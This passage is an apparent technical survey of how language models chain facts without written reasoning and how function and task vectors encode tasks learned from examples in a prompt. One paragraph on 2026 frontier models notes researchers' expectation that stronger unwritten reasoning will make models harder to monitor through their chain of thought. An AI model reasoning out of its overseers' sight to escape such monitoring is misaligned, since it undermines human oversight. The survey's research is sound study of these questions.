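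Because the substitute might work differently from the model, the researchers also intervened on the model itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". Features for places that are not US states, such as British Columbia, also worked but had to be applied more strongly. The second hop therefore uses the result of the first. However, the researchers got a satisfying explanation from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other two-hop questions may not work this way.

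### When models skip the intermediate result

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) compared the two routes on 18 tasks. Each prompt contained ten examples and a query, such as a film title to be matched with its director's birth year, and did not name the relations. They first measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each hop separately. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for one with 405 billion, but it didn't improve between 70 and 405 billion.

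When the 3-billion-parameter model answered a question correctly, the logit lens sometimes showed the intermediate result and sometimes did not. For the task of giving a word's antonym in Spanish, as in "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico", the English antonym showed up clearly in the middle of the network. For the task of going from a film to its director's birth year, as in *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942, the lens showed no sign of the director. Most individual questions were also close to one extreme or the other, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on a scale where 1 means that the intermediate result ranked first at some layer.

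The strength of the intermediate signal was only weakly related to a task's accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the direct route was not just a sign of poor performance. The logit lens can miss information, but a second decoding method and interventions on the intermediate result supported the same division.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked if the geometry of the embeddings predicts whether a model computes an intermediate result. For each task, they fitted one fixed vector that, when added to the input's starting embedding, should give the output vector for the final answer. The better the fit, the weaker the sign of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65), and four other models gave similar results. They suggest that a model treats a relation as a single step if training has already arranged its inputs and outputs this way, and otherwise computes the hops. But only 12 tasks had enough correct answers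 to include, and the output vectors for birth years may be so similar that one fixed vector comes close to all of them, whatever the film.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A model that goes directly from the starting entity to the answer may just be relying on words that appear together in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because she is American. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate result was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

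Invented facts rule out such shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model that learned that an invented person lives in Dallas might then be able to name the person's state.

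One possible explanation is that models store well-known facts in more than one place. Hochman and colleagues found that a second set of deeper layers could also retrieve most facts, and a second hop could use those layers. A 2024 experiment by Boshi Wang and colleagues supports this. They trained a transformer from scratch on synthetic facts and some of the two-hop questions that follow from them. After very long training, it could combine facts in new ways, but only if those facts had already appeared in other two-hop questions. The researchers concluded that nothing in training pushed the network to store the remaining facts in its later layers, where a second hop would need them.

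### Composing bijections

Transformers can do better when the links are rules that apply to any input. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues trained small models on strings of six symbols drawn from an alphabet of ten. Some functions were bijections, which replace each symbol with another so that no two symbols share a replacement, and others rearranged the string. Each prompt listed up to five functions to apply in order. With a choice of four functions or no change at each of the five positions, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. If any of the 20 functions can appear at any position, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million.

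After training on a small share of these chains, the models could carry out many that they had never seen. They generalised better when they wrote out the string after each function than when they gave only the final string. If a function had always appeared at the same position in training, the models failed on some chains that moved it elsewhere, even though they knew the function. Ramesh and colleagues' analysis suggests that attention selects the function to apply and the MLP layers carry it out.

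### Why chaining in one pass is expensive

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that chaining facts without writing down the intermediate steps also requires more capacity. In their geometric account, a subject's embedding contains its attribute for every relation. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", the model can get the wife from the embedding of x. The wife's embedding contains her mother, but the model looks up embeddings only for tokens in the text, and the wife's name isn't there.

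One solution is for the embedding of x to contain the answer to every possible chain. With two relations, mother and spouse, there are four chains of two hops: mother's mother, mother's spouse, spouse's mother and spouse's spouse. In general, R relations and k hops give R^k chains, so 16 relations and four hops give 65,536. The embedding dimension and the MLP width have to grow in proportion to the number of chains.

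The alternative is to keep the embeddings small and store the facts in the MLP layers. The network then has one layer per hop, and each layer's MLP must be wide enough to look up any of the N × R facts, where N is the number of subjects. The facts have to be available again at every hop, the same problem Biran and colleagues found in trained models.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to any design. Let D be the number of bits in one embedding and W the number of bits in all the attention and MLP weights. A transformer that answers every k-hop question correctly in one pass must satisfy

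W ≥ max{ (R − 1)N log₂(N/e) − ND, p[R^k(log₂ N − 1) − D] } − RD

where e is about 2.718 and p is N/(2R^(2k)), rounded down. The proof counts how many different sets of facts are possible and shows that too few bits can't distinguish them. The table applies the formula to four relations, two hops and 2²⁰ subjects (about a million), so that it takes 20 bits to name one subject.

| Bits per embedding | What the embedding has room for | Minimum bits in the weights |
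|---|---|---|
| 40 | Two of the subject's four direct facts | 16.4 million |
| 100 | All four direct facts, but not all 16 two-hop answers | 417,000 |
| 400 | All 16 two-hop answers | None |

In the first case, the weights have to store much of the factual knowledge. In the middle case, they have to supply only what the embeddings can't, although Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that the true minimum there is higher than their formula gives. In the last case, the weights only have to select the right answer. The minimum disappears at about 303 bits per embedding for two hops, 1,180 for three, and 3,240 for four.

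Writing out the intermediate steps avoids this problem. Once the model has written the wife's name, it can look up her embedding, which leaves only a one-hop question. A single layer is then enough for any number of hops, with an MLP width proportional to R log N and an embedding dimension proportional to R log N + k.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 2,048 subjects. When the models wrote out the intermediate steps, they were almost perfect even with 16 relations and four hops. Without those steps, accuracy fell sharply as relations and hops were added. Some of that drop may be due to depth, because these models had only one layer, while the theoretical designs without written steps have one layer per hop. Random facts are also the hardest case, because real facts have regularities, such as spouses often living in the same country,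 that could reduce the capacity needed.

### Frontier models in 2026

The largest models can now follow longer chains without written reasoning. In a 2026 blog post, Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, many of them newly written. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model. Several questions involve an airport named after an inventor. The answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the questions differ in how they identify the city the airport serves.

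| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on 1,000 questions of up to ten hops from the n-hop lookup benchmark. The post classifies this benchmark as abstract reasoning, so the result may not extend to chains of facts stored in the model's weights.

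It isn't clear why Astra does so much better. Subramani suspects that it is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. The model could then use facts stored in its early layers for a later hop, much as it could when Biran and colleagues copied states backwards. But Sebastian Raschka calls the accounts of Astra's architecture rumours. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without written steps improves with some architectural changes, and also as models get better at predicting text. They expect this trend to make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

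These tests measure only answers, so they don't show which route Astra takes. But direct associations probably don't explain its answers to the airport questions, because few texts would connect Einstein's birthplace with the length of an inventor's surname.

### Stored relations as edges that can be joined

In a knowledge graph, you can follow one edge from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. A model that has stored both facts may still fail to combine them in a single forward pass, so a graph of the individual facts it has stored would overstate which questions it can answer without writing out intermediate steps.

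Linear relational embeddings (LREs) can't be chained directly either, because an LRE maps a middle-layer hidden state to a final-layer one. Applied to Dallas, the LRE for a city's state would give a final-layer hidden state that favours the word "Texas", but the LRE for capitals needs a middle-layer hidden state for Texas as a subject. If the model writes "Texas", it then processes the word as a new token and produces that middle-layer state. A person who has read the two triples out of the model can also combine them outside it, and might reach conclusions that the model would not produce itself.

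A graph of single facts could also leave out links that the model uses. If a model goes directly from *Cape Fear* to 1942, it has in effect stored a separate relation from films to their directors' birth years. Changing the film's stored director might then leave the model's answer about the birth year unchanged.

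## How do examples in a prompt become a function the model can apply?

To continue "hot, cold; tall, short; early," with "late", a model has to infer from the examples that it should give opposites. Performing a task from examples without any change to the weights is called in-context learning (ICL). In 2023, two research groups independently found that a model's hidden states contain a vector for the inferred task. Inserting this vector into a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task.

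### Extracting a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-J many lists of antonyms, recorded the hidden state at the last token after layer 12, and averaged these states. They then gave the model single words with no examples and added the average to its hidden state. GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

To find out which part of the hidden state carried the task, they examined the attention heads, since only these can bring information from the examples to the last token. For each task t, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten examples each. They then averaged the output a_j of every head j at the last token:

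ā_j^t = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_j(p)

where the sum runs over the prompts p in the set P_t.

Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The model can't learn the relation from such a prompt, p̃, and usually gives the right answer y a lower probability. The researchers reran these prompts, each time replacing one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measured how much the probability recovered:

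effect of head j = P(y | p̃, with a_j replaced by ā_j^t) − P(y | p̃)

They averaged this effect over many prompts and 18 tasks and ranked the heads. Even the most influential of GPT-J's 448 heads raised the probability by only about 5 percentage points, so they combined the top ten. The function vector (FV) for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v_t = Σ ā_j^t

where j now runs over the top ten heads. The same ten heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ. At the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "short".

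The researchers use an FV by adding it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The ten heads are in different layers, but they all write to the same residual stream, so it makes sense to add their outputs. Adding each head's average output at its own layer worked about equally well for most tasks.

### Using the vector in other prompts

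Todd and colleagues tested over 40 tasks, and the table gives averages for six of them: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They scored only words that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so 100% would mean that the FV fully replaces the examples. Including the other words made little difference.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with FV | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with FV |
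|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Examples with shuffled answers still help, because a list of countries with the wrong capitals shows that the answers should be capitals. Without examples, adding the average of the whole hidden state raised GPT-J's score to only 9.5%, so selecting the attention heads made a large difference. On 34 further tasks without examples, GPT-J scored 46.1% with the function vector and Llama 2 70B scored 74.2%. The vector barely improved GPT-J's score on a few tasks, such as giving a synonym or naming an athlete's sport.

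FVs also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "improvement", means' with "to make better", but with the antonym FV it continues with "deterioration". Across many words, the right antonym appeared within five tokens 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the FV. After "When I think of x, I usually", where x stands for the word, the success rate rose from 0% to 61.1%. The FV for capitals made GPT-J continue "A couple years ago I visited Mongolia, and" with "I was in Ulaanbaatar". The French FV sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French, although the examples used to build the FV contained only single words. Results varied with the sentence, and the past-tense FV succeeded only 16.1% of the time after "When I think of x, I usually".

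### Why the vector seems to trigger a computation

A linear relational embedding (LRE) approximates the whole step from a subject to its object, while a function vector (FV) seems to select which step the rest of the network carries out.

Function vectors (FVs) work when added in the early and middle layers but have almost no effect in the last third of the network. If an FV pushed the output directly towards the right answer, it should work at any depth, because the residual stream would carry it to the output layer. It fails when too few layers remain, which suggests that the layers after it use it to compute the answer. The drop could also partly reflect size, since a vector added late may be small compared with the sum that earlier layers have built up.

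Another argument doesn't depend on layers. Todd and colleagues extracted one function vector for "next item" and another for "previous item" from examples that mixed days, months, letters and numbers. With the "next item" vector, GPT-J answers "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". With the "previous item" vector, it answers "Saturday" for "Sunday" and "November" for "December".

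The "next item" and "previous item" FVs can't both work for all seven days if each only changes every possible answer's score by a fixed amount, whatever the query. For "next item" to work, Tuesday must score higher than Sunday when the query is Monday, Wednesday must score higher than Monday when the query is Tuesday, and so on. Each day appears once on the higher side and once on the lower side of these seven comparisons, so the fixed amounts cancel when we add them up. The model's original scores must therefore favour next days over previous days in total. But for "previous item" to work, the same scores must favour previous days over next days in total.

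Decoding the FVs with the logit lens might suggest otherwise. The FV for capitals gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the FV for past tenses gives "received", "changed" and "killed". Perhaps these vectors simply make capitals or past tenses more likely. (The antonym FV gives words about reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the French FV gives mostly meaningless fragments.)

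To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to almost the same token probabilities as the original FV. One version matched the FV's top 100 tokens, and the other matched all 50,000 or so in the vocabulary. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with each vector on prompts without examples.

| Task | Original FV | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
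| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Matching a function vector's top tokens is usually far from enough to reproduce its effect, and even a near-perfect match over the whole vocabulary loses some of it. The middle layers can presumably use directions in the function vector that have little effect on the output layer.

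The FV's effect also depends on the query. When the query was South Africa, the FV for capitals made "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", about a hundred times as likely. It made "London" only about four times as likely, although "London" is among the top tokens of the FV itself. The FV determined which kind of fact the model retrieved about South Africa.

### Task vectors, a parallel discovery

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result by a different method. They describe ICL as two steps,

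T(S, x) = f(x; A(S))

where T is the model's answer given the examples S and the query x. The first step, A, turns the examples into a vector θ. The second, f, applies θ to the query without looking at the examples again.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" separates learning a task from applying it. The paper first runs the model on a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saves the whole hidden state at the last arrow, after some middle layer, as θ. "Plum" is a dummy query, which keeps information about the real query out of θ. The paper then runs the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaces the hidden state at the arrow with θ. If the model answers "Yellow", it must have got the task from θ and the query "Corn" from the prompt.

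Across 18 tasks and seven models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using θ in place of the examples kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without examples or θ, the models reached only 10% to 20%.

But in a normal prompt, the later layers can still attend to the examples, so they might not rely on θ. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and inserted the task vector for another. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With examples of picking the last item in a list and a vector for picking the first, it gave the first item 78% of the time. The later layers mostly applied the vector's task even when the examples showed a different one.

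A task vector is the complete hidden state from one prompt, and it replaces the state at the new position. A function vector contains only the average output of selected attention heads, and it is added to the existing state. Adding works better in ordinary sentences because overwriting would erase what the model had computed at that token. A task vector may also carry information unrelated to the task, although Hendel and colleagues found that vectors from different examples of the same task form tight clusters.

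### Adding functions together

If FVs represent functions, adding them might combine the functions. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy repeats the first item (Italy), First-Capital gives the first item's capital (Rome), and Last-Copy repeats the last item (France). From the FVs for these three tasks, they built one for Last-Capital, which should give Paris:

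v(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy)

This should work if each FV has one part that selects an item and another that determines what to do with it. The right-hand side is then

(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

The table compares this sum with an FV extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with ordinary ICL. These scores cover all lists, including those the model gets wrong when given examples.

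| Task | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, direct FV | GPT-J, sum | Llama 2 70B, ten examples | Llama 2 70B, direct FV | Llama 2 70B, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Last-Capitalize-First-Letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Last-Present-Past | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Last-Singular-Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
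| Last-Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Last-English-French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In GPT-J, the sum did almost twice as well as ten examples on Last-Capital, but on Last-Antonym it scored only 7%, compared with 25% for the examples. Addition is probably not the main cause of that failure, because the direct FV for Last-Antonym did even worse. The same is true of translation in Llama 2 70B, where neither vector came close to the 84% the model reaches with examples. Addition seems to lower the score more in Llama 2 13B, where the direct FV for Last-Capital scored 73% and the sum only 37%.

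Addition also has a more general limit: it ignores order, which often matters when we apply functions. The mother of someone's spouse is their mother-in-law, while the spouse of someone's mother is usually their father. A plain sum of the FVs for "mother" and "spouse" would be the same vector in both cases. For "mother's mother", the sum would be twice the FV for "mother", which is a stronger version of the same vector.

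The list tasks avoid this problem because selecting and converting can happen in either order. One can pick the last country, France, and then find its capital, or convert every country to its capital and then pick the last one. Todd and colleagues suggest that separate mechanisms may select the word and transform it, which would explain why adding their vectors works. Success on these tasks therefore doesn't show that addition could chain two relations, as in "the capital of the state containing Dallas".

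### How the examples add up

An FV comes from attention heads, and an attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, use this to write down exactly what examples do to a head's output u:

u = wu' + c

Here u' is what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples, and w is the share of its attention that goes to everything except the examples. The vector c is the weighted sum of what the head takes from the examples. If 70% of the attention goes to the examples, w is 0.3, and the output is 0.3u' + c.

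Within a task, w and c change little from one query to the next, which helps explain why a fixed vector can replace the examples. But adding a fixed vector leaves out the scaling by w. Xiong and colleagues stored the average w and c for each head and applied them to new queries. In four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this worked better overall than function vectors and task vectors, which did badly when the answer needed several steps of reasoning.

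Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how much each example contributes. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they defined an FV for a single prompt as the sum of the selected heads' outputs at its last token. They then blocked that token from attending to all but one example, which gave a vector v_i for example i alone. The FV for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum,

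v ≈ Σ w_i v_i

where the weights w_i depend only on an example's position and are the same for every prompt in a task. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the actual FV was at least 0.925. When the researchers inserted the sum into prompts without examples, it recovered most of the FV's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a similar account of task vectors, as linear combinations of the examples before them.

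Some examples are more informative than others. "Cut, cut" fits both the past tense and the rule "repeat the word", while "go, went" rules out repetition. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one. In one past-tense task, three of the ten examples were clear, and these three received 61% of the attention that the heads gave to examples. When the researchers blocked the examples from attending to each other, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an even split would give. So the model seems to compare the examples with each other before it combines them.

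This comparison could improve the FV by changing which examples the heads attend to or what information they take from each one. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by running the model with and without attention between examples, then mixing the heads' internal vectors from both runs. Changing where the heads attended usually gave the larger and more consistent improvement, while changing what information they took sometimes made the FV worse.

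The attention heads in this study attended more to examples that identify the task, whereas many theoretical models of in-context learning assume that attention favours examples whose inputs resemble the query. In ordinary prompts without ambiguous examples, attention depended mostly on position, with later examples receiving more.

### When the vector appears in a prompt

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the model's representation of the task is usable only at certain tokens in the prompt. They gave question-and-answer prompts to Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and extracted hidden states from several formatting tokens that every example shares. In most tasks, only the state at the colon just before the answer could make the model perform the task without examples.

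A linear probe, by contrast, could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from nearly any of these tokens after the first full example. Differences in vocabulary between some of the tasks make this easier, but the probe also did well on tasks with the same vocabulary. Information that identifies the task is therefore present long before it takes a form that can make the model perform the task.

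In 12 of the 14 tasks, the vector at the colon improved with more examples. The two exceptions involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models did much better at counting, but the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which it may not compress into one vector.

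Some tasks require several answers, such as giving the antonyms of three words. In some of these, the vector produced the first answer but its effect faded over the rest. When each answer required a different task, the vector usually triggered only the first task. The model seems to prepare the later tasks at the commas before their answers, but inserting vectors at the commas alone did not restore full performance. All these tests changed one token at one layer, so they could miss a representation spread over several tokens or layers.

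### How the ability develops in training

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on a task where they knew exactly what it had to infer. Each example paired 16 input numbers with an output that depended on only four of them. Those four formed one of four non-overlapping sets, and the model had to infer from the examples which set mattered and the weight of each number in it. Without noise, predicting the output takes only four examples if the relevant set is known, but may take 16 if it isn't.

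Early in training, the hidden states for the four sets overlapped, and the model behaved as if any of the 16 numbers might matter. Then the states for one set separated from the rest, and the model's error on that set dropped sharply. The other three separated later, again as the errors fell, so the model learned to identify the task and to act on it at the same time. Replacing a hidden state with the average for a different set raised the error, which showed that the model was using these states to choose its method.

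Separate representations don't always develop. In another experiment, Han and colleagues mixed several kinds of regression problem, and the hidden states for different kinds overlapped even though the model solved most kinds well. Tests on the attention heads suggested that the model used one method for all the kinds it could solve, so it may not have needed to distinguish them.

In a real language model the change is more gradual. Han and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo-7B on tasks such as picking out the first noun in a sentence. For each hidden state, they checked whether most of its ten nearest neighbours came from the same task. The share of hidden states that met this test rose during training, along with in-context learning accuracy.

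If early layers identify the task and later layers carry it out, training the early layers should improve task identification. Han and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B. On logical operations with binary numbers, fine-tuning the first ten layers raised accuracy from 26% to 90%, while fine-tuning the last ten raised it to 66%. The tasks became easier to tell apart in the hidden states only when the first ten layers were trained. But changing early layers also changes the input to every later layer, so better task identification may not be the only reason accuracy rose.

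The heads that produce FVs also develop gradually. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tracked both these heads and a simpler type, called induction heads, through the training of seven Pythia models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads may account for most ICL.

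Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when ICL accuracy began to improve. FV heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many of them had started as induction heads and lost that behaviour as their contribution to FVs grew, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract FV mechanism. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still develop. Some FV heads never behaved like induction heads, so copying can't be the only way they develop.

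## What do function vectors leave out?

A function vector can make a model give antonyms or capital cities with no examples in the prompt. That leaves open how much of in-context learning relies on such vectors, and whether the vector represents a relation or only triggers it in certain prompts.

### Induction heads and FV heads

An older explanation of in-context learning (ICL) relies on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying from earlier in the text. Copying can't produce "late" as the opposite of "early" if "late" isn't in the prompt. But several studies have found that removing induction heads makes models worse at learning from examples.

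Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and FV heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token it should copy. They found FV heads with the patching test that Todd and colleagues used. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models FV heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

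This correlation affects the results of removing heads. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing either induction heads or FV heads lowered accuracy, but removing FV heads lowered it more. They then removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of FV heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Earlier studies may therefore have credited induction heads with the effects of heads that act as both types.

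The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on this kind of task, although they tested them on different tasks. The result also depends on the definition of ICL. The 2022 paper that linked ICL to induction heads measured ICL as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing FV heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank as models grew. FVs therefore explain how models learn a task from examples better than they explain how predictions improve over a long text.

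### Does the vector act like a single example?

Dong and colleagues, in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an injected task vector works like one example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. Their argument uses a simplified transformer with linear attention. Given examples (x_i, y_i) and a query x, this model's prediction is, up to a constant,

Σ y_i (x_i · x)

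This is the same as multiplying x by the matrix Σ y_i x_i^T, which has the form of the associative memory that Nichani and colleagues studied. If a single blended example (u, v) replaces the list, the matrix is

W = v u^T

and every output is a multiple of v. A non-zero matrix whose outputs all lie along one direction has rank one.

A rank-one matrix can't perform most two-way mappings, such as one that changes "a" to "A" and also "A" to "a". Suppose W swaps two non-zero vectors, so that Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y are then multiples of v, so y = cx for some number c. It follows that

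x = Wy = W(cx) = c(Wx) = cy = c²x

Therefore c² = 1, and y is either x or −x. Both are possible, since the rank-one matrix xx^T/|x|² leaves x unchanged and −xx^T/|x|² reverses it. By contrast, the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank two, so it can swap (2, 1) and (−2, 1).

Dong and colleagues tested two-way mappings on Llama-7B. The table compares ordinary ICL, using ten examples, with a task vector.

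| Task | One way, ICL | One way, vector | Reverse, ICL | Reverse, vector | Both ways, ICL | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 82% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present to past | 98% | 91% | 99% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 94% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copy a letter | – | – | – | – | 100% | 98% |
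| Antonym | – | – | – | – | 83% | 73% |

A vector that always worked in one direction would be right for about half of the two-way queries. On the letter task, the model with the vector usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. This is the clearest failure of the vector because the model was perfect on this task with ordinary ICL, whereas it did badly on the French and past-tense tasks even with examples in the prompt.

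Dong and colleagues explain the two successes with the exceptions in the proof. Copying corresponds to y = x, and they treat antonyms as y = −x. But "hot" and "cold" are both adjectives about temperature, so their full vectors are unlikely to be exact opposites. A simpler explanation is that the antonym relation is its own inverse, so "give the opposite" is the right instruction for either word in a pair, whereas a two-way translation task requires a different instruction for each language.

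Taken literally, the rank-one argument also rules out tasks that the vector can do. If every output were a multiple of v, one vector couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", yet the vector for upper case produced the correct answer 91% of the time. The layers after the injection must supply the specific answer for each input, so the proof is only an analogy for what happens in Llama.

Dong and colleagues also tried inserting a separate vector at every arrow in prompts with one to four examples. In the simplified model, more vectors should allow a matrix of higher rank. In Llama-13B, the extra vectors raised accuracy on two-way tasks by only about 1 to 2 percentage points over inserting one vector in the same prompts, so rank may not be the main obstacle. The 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* keeps the claim that a task vector encodes a single example,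 but its central conjecture no longer specifies a linear combination.

### Tasks that need several vectors

Most tests of task vectors use tasks with one-word answers. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built a set of 3,096 more varied tasks from instructions such as "rewrite the sentence in the imperative". They tested Llama 3 8B and had another language model mark the answers from 0 to 10. Even at the best layer, the average mark for correctness with a task vector was below 3. With a task vector, the model could turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water" and classify football results as sport. When the task was to label each word's part of speech, the model repeated the sentence, although it could do the task when given examples.

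The model scored higher for giving the right kind of answer than for giving the correct one, so the vector carried some information about the task. To find where the rest was, Tikhonov and colleagues asked the model to convert descriptions of cars into a structured record with fields for colour, city and model. They compared one vector, placed at the arrow before the record, with separate vectors taken from the matching punctuation marks in an example record.

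The probability of the field name "color" at the right place was 0.81 with the separate vector, compared with 0.00 with either the single vector or no vector. The probability of the car's actual colour rose from 0.02 to 0.61. A vector taken just before "green" in the example could make the model write "red" for a red car, so it carried the instruction to give the car's colour rather than the colour green. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a usable task representation often appears only just before the model needs it. The comparison is uneven, though, because the separate vectors are applied exactly where each answer is due, while the single vector has to influence the whole record from its beginning.

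Some failures may also come from the way researchers extract the vectors. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that vectors trained directly for a task are more accurate than extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers and positions. But training might find a vector that the model never produces from examples, so the success of trained vectors doesn't show how ordinary in-context learning works.

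### Tasks the model has not seen before

Language models learn antonyms and capitals during training, so examples only need to indicate which task to perform. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied what happens when the task is new. They trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of a loaded die, where each set of probabilities is a task.

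When training included only three tasks, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of three task vectors, plus a part for the current token. As the sequence grew, the weights shifted towards the correct task, closely following the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to each task given the rolls so far.

The researchers then added many rarer tasks, which together made up 10% of the training data. With enough variety, the models also learned to handle dice they had never seen. On these new tasks, the models' hidden states were nearly orthogonal to the task vectors for the three common tasks. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal anyway, so Yan and colleagues also intervened.

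Suppressing the directions of the three task vectors erased all the benefit of context on the common dice but only 12% of it on new dice. Suppressing another set of directions, found by optimisation, erased 96% of the benefit on new dice and 4% on the common ones. Models trained on linear regression and on sequences where each symbol depends on the previous one showed a similar division.

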